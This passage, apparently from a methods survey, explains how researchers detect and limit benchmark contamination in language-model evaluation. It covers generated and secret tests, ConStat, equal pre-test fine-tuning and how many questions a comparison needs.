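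Zhu and colleagues calculate how unlikely it is that two questions will be the same. Leaving aside changes of wording,

number of possible trees = (number of operations to choose from)^(operations in the tree) × (number of values to choose from)^(numbers at the bottom)

With six possible operations and ten possible values, the hardest level has 6⁷ × 10⁸, or about 28 trillion, possible trees. The easiest has only 6 × 10² = 600, and each test draws 500 questions. A generator therefore protects against memorisation only at settings with many possible questions.

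Four of the eight models scored zero on every task, although three of them had done very well on older benchmarks. Zhu and colleagues suggest that those benchmarks were contaminated or that the models' training data was poor. But one task asks whether a logical expression is true or false, so guessing would score about half. The models more likely scored zero because they did not put their answers inside the required brackets.

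The generator varies the numbers and the shape of the tree but writes every fact in the same plain form. Zhu and colleagues considered having GPT-4 turn the trees into natural stories, but decided against it because they could not easily check the results. The method also needs tasks with a clear structure, so it suits arithmetic better than judging whether an argument is persuasive.

A developer can also train on the generator's output. When Zhu and colleagues did this with Llama 2, the model improved on their seven tasks and on six existing benchmarks, including GSM8K. It also improved on dynamic programming problems, which it had not been trained on, so the gain was not just shallow.

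Islam and colleagues have extended the method to subjects such as machine learning and finance. Gemini 3.1 Pro reads a textbook chapter and plans a series of solution steps, then writes a multiple-choice question that requires those steps. Claude Opus 4.6 checks each step, which is easier than solving the question from scratch. When experts solved random samples of the questions, they found errors in 3% of the machine learning answers and none of the finance answers. Both models later took the test, which may have favored Gemini in particular, since a model's own questions are probably easier for it.

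Changing the setting of a question can matter as much as changing its numbers. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) describes tests of whether AI agents behave like the people in classic psychology experiments. Llama 70B seemed to reproduce a well-known conformity result, with an effect of 46%, but the effect fell to 4% when the researchers replaced the experiment's surface content. The same kind of change increased a framing effect. Testers therefore need several new settings, because a single one could raise or lower a score for reasons unrelated to memory.

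### Questions kept secret

Test questions don't always have to be new to the model. Talwar (2026) proves in *Toward a Theory of Evaluability* that, if a tester sees only the model's answers to questions it may have trained on, the score is reliable only when a small number of questions cover nearly all of the intended use. For example, a transit company's chatbot should be able to say what a monthly pass costs, and it doesn't matter whether it saw that question in training. Most probes, however, use a few questions to represent an endless variety, so a model could memorise those few and fail on all the others.

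Extra questions can help even without an answer key. If a model correctly answers 36 × 47 = 1,692, a tester can also ask for 551 × 47 and 515 × 47. Those two answers should differ by 1,692, because 551 − 515 = 36. A model that had only memorised the first product would almost certainly fail. Talwar shows that these checks, called self-correctors, make evaluation possible for some kinds of question. They depend on a mathematical rule that connects the answers.

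Researchers can write a secret test to match an old public benchmark, as Scale AI did with GSM1k. *Benchmark Inflation* (Haimes et al., 2024) proposes a method for doing this. Matching the original's difficulty years later takes a lot of work, so it is easier to hold back some of the questions when a benchmark is first made.

Secrecy also has a drawback, because developers cannot remove near-copies of questions they have never seen. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* could check its training tasks against test items only because those items were available. If a secret question resembles something on the web, the near-copy will stay in the training data, and outsiders will be unable to find out.

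Repeated use can also make a secret test less reliable, as with the ARC Prize leaderboards. Suppose a developer submits 20 versions of a model, each with a true accuracy of 50%, to a secret test of 100 questions and releases the one with the highest score. Each score has a standard error of 5 points, so if the scores were independent, the highest would be about 9 points too high on average. Versions of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so the real effect would be smaller.

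Talwar mentions two ways that encryption can protect the questions. Jacovi and colleagues suggest encrypting the published test files, so that web crawlers collect only unreadable text, and adding a canary, a distinctive string that helps developers find and remove any copies. These measures prevent accidental leaks, but the tester still has to decrypt the questions before sending them to a company's model.

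Chandran and colleagues propose using homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. The company would run its model on the encrypted questions and return encrypted answers that only the tester could read. This would prevent the leak that forced the ARC Prize Foundation to keep a separate semi-private set. But such calculations are far slower than ordinary ones, a serious obstacle for large models.

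### ConStat: comparing a model with others

ConStat, the statistical method by Dekoninck and colleagues introduced at the start, works as follows:

1. Choose a reference test to compare with the benchmark. It can contain the same questions reworded, new questions of the same kind, or a different benchmark for the same ability.
2. Run about 20 other models on both tests, and add an imaginary model that guesses at random.
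3. Rank the scores on each test separately, pair the best with the best, the second best with the second best and so on, and fit a smooth curve through the pairs.
4. Use the curve to convert the suspect model's reference score into a predicted benchmark score. The excess is its actual score minus the prediction.
5. Repeat the calculation many times with random resamples of the models and questions, to see how far chance could change the excess.

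To test the method, Dekoninck and colleagues trained 61 models on benchmark questions or rewordings of them. With reworded questions as the reference, ConStat detected 89% of the models trained on the original wording. With new questions as the reference, it detected 98% of all the models, compared with 71% for the best rival method. Its estimates of the excess were also close to the true values. But all 61 models were contaminated, so these rates don't show how often the method would wrongly flag an uncontaminated model.

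Mistral 7B, a publicly available model, scored 8 points higher on GSM8K than expected from its performance on new questions. The three leading models of that size on a popular leaderboard scored about 7 points higher than expected. Dekoninck and colleagues suggest that selection could explain this, because the leaderboard had thousands of entries and developers often tune merged models by their benchmark scores.

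The result is harder to interpret when the reference is a different benchmark. Phi-2 scored 39 points higher on GSM8K than its score on another mathematics test, MathQA, predicted. Dekoninck and colleagues think this is because models could write out their reasoning on GSM8K but had to answer MathQA in one token. On GSM1k, a test written by people to match GSM8K, Phi-2 scored only 6 points lower than on GSM8K.

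ConStat also misses inflation that all the models share. If every developer has trained on the same recipe, the inflated scores will look normal on the curve. The method is therefore better at finding one suspicious model than at judging whether a whole generation of models has overcome a weakness.

### Giving every model the same practice

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues deal with widespread practice by fine-tuning every model on the same task material, which removed the newer models' lead on MMLU and GSM8K. To measure that lead, they fitted

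accuracy = chance level + α × max(0, log compute − threshold) + θ × (1 if newer, 0 if older)

where θ is the lead of newer models over older ones with the same pretraining compute.

To test the method, they created a lead themselves. They took only older models and trained copies of them on task material, which put the copies ahead of the originals by 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K. When they then gave all the models the same further training, both leads fell to 0.6 points.

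In another experiment, the newer models had almost no lead on two other benchmarks, ARC Challenge and HellaSwag, when the researchers scored each model by which answer text it assigned the highest probability. When the same questions listed the options for the model to choose from, the newer models led by 12 and 11 points. Memorised questions would have helped in both formats, so the newer models had mostly learned to be better at multiple choice.

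In a follow-up, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, applied the method to 61 models and 24 benchmarks. They measured how well the benchmarks agreed on the ranking of the models using Kendall's tau:

tau = share of model pairs in the same order − share in the opposite order

Equal practice raised the average from 0.52 to 0.76. Ignoring ties, this means two benchmarks agreed on about 88% of model pairs, up from 76%.

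The method needs practice material and permission to fine-tune, which many companies don't give outsiders for their best models. Zhang and colleagues used only benchmarks with at least 1,000 training examples and models with no more than 14 billion parameters. Even after equal practice, a model that has memorised the actual test questions may keep an advantage.

The results also describe what a model can do after practice, which may differ from what it can do when a user first opens it. If an older model fails a probe, a newer one passes, and both pass after equal practice, the newer model may already have had that practice. It may instead have a broader ability that the older one can match only on this kind of question. A control test could help tell which. But if the newer model stays ahead after equal practice, practice probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

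### How many questions a comparison needs

Suppose a model scores 70% on a published set and 60% on an equally difficult secret twin. If each set has n questions, the standard error of the 10-point difference is

√(0.7 × 0.3 / n + 0.6 × 0.4 / n) = √(0.45 / n)

| Questions per set | Standard error | 95% interval for the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.7 points | −3 to 23 points |
| 1,000 | 2.1 points | 6 to 14 points |

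With 100 questions per set, the result is compatible with no inflation. A test of that size would miss a real 10-point difference about two times in three, and an 80% chance of detecting one requires about 350 questions per set. LiveBench has 1,000 questions, but most of its tasks have about 50, too few to compare small gains on a single task.

Comparing two versions of a test is more precise when both use the same questions. Song and colleagues looked for contamination by having one copy of a model garble 100 benchmark questions before another copy answered them. They treat any higher score on the garbled questions than on the intact ones as an anomaly, because garbling should not help. But if garbling has little effect on a model, chance alone will make the garbled score slightly higher nearly half the time. Trying several garbled versions makes it even more likely that at least one will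 score higher, so the size of the gain and its consistency across versions matter more than whether there is any gain.

### Matching the design to the threat

The table assumes that the question format is public, as it is for most probes, and that ConStat's reference set consists of new questions of the same kind as those in the original test.

| Threat | Dated test | Generated test | Secret test | ConStat | Equal practice |
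|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copies | Rules them out if the cutoff date is right | Makes them very unlikely if there are enough possible questions | Rules them out while the questions stay secret | Detects the inflation if other models lack it | May leave the advantage in place |
| Semantic duplicates | Misses recycled ideas | Misses them if the training data has similar questions | Misses them, and developers cannot filter them out | Misses gains that carry over to new questions | Reduces the advantage |
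| Training on the recipe | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it | Largely removes the advantage |
| Targeted fixes | Catches a fix for known questions only | Catches a fix for known questions only | Catches a fix for known questions only | Catches a fix for known questions only | Reduces the advantage if the practice covers the same type |
| Faulty questions | Contestants may find errors, but new questions have had less checking | Avoids most wrong answers, but one bug can affect many questions | Outsiders cannot check them | Cancels faults that affect all models equally | Does not correct them |
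| Leakage during testing | Affects later models, until new questions replace the old | Does not affect newly drawn questions | Remains a risk unless the questions stay encrypted | May detect the inflation afterwards | Does not prevent it |
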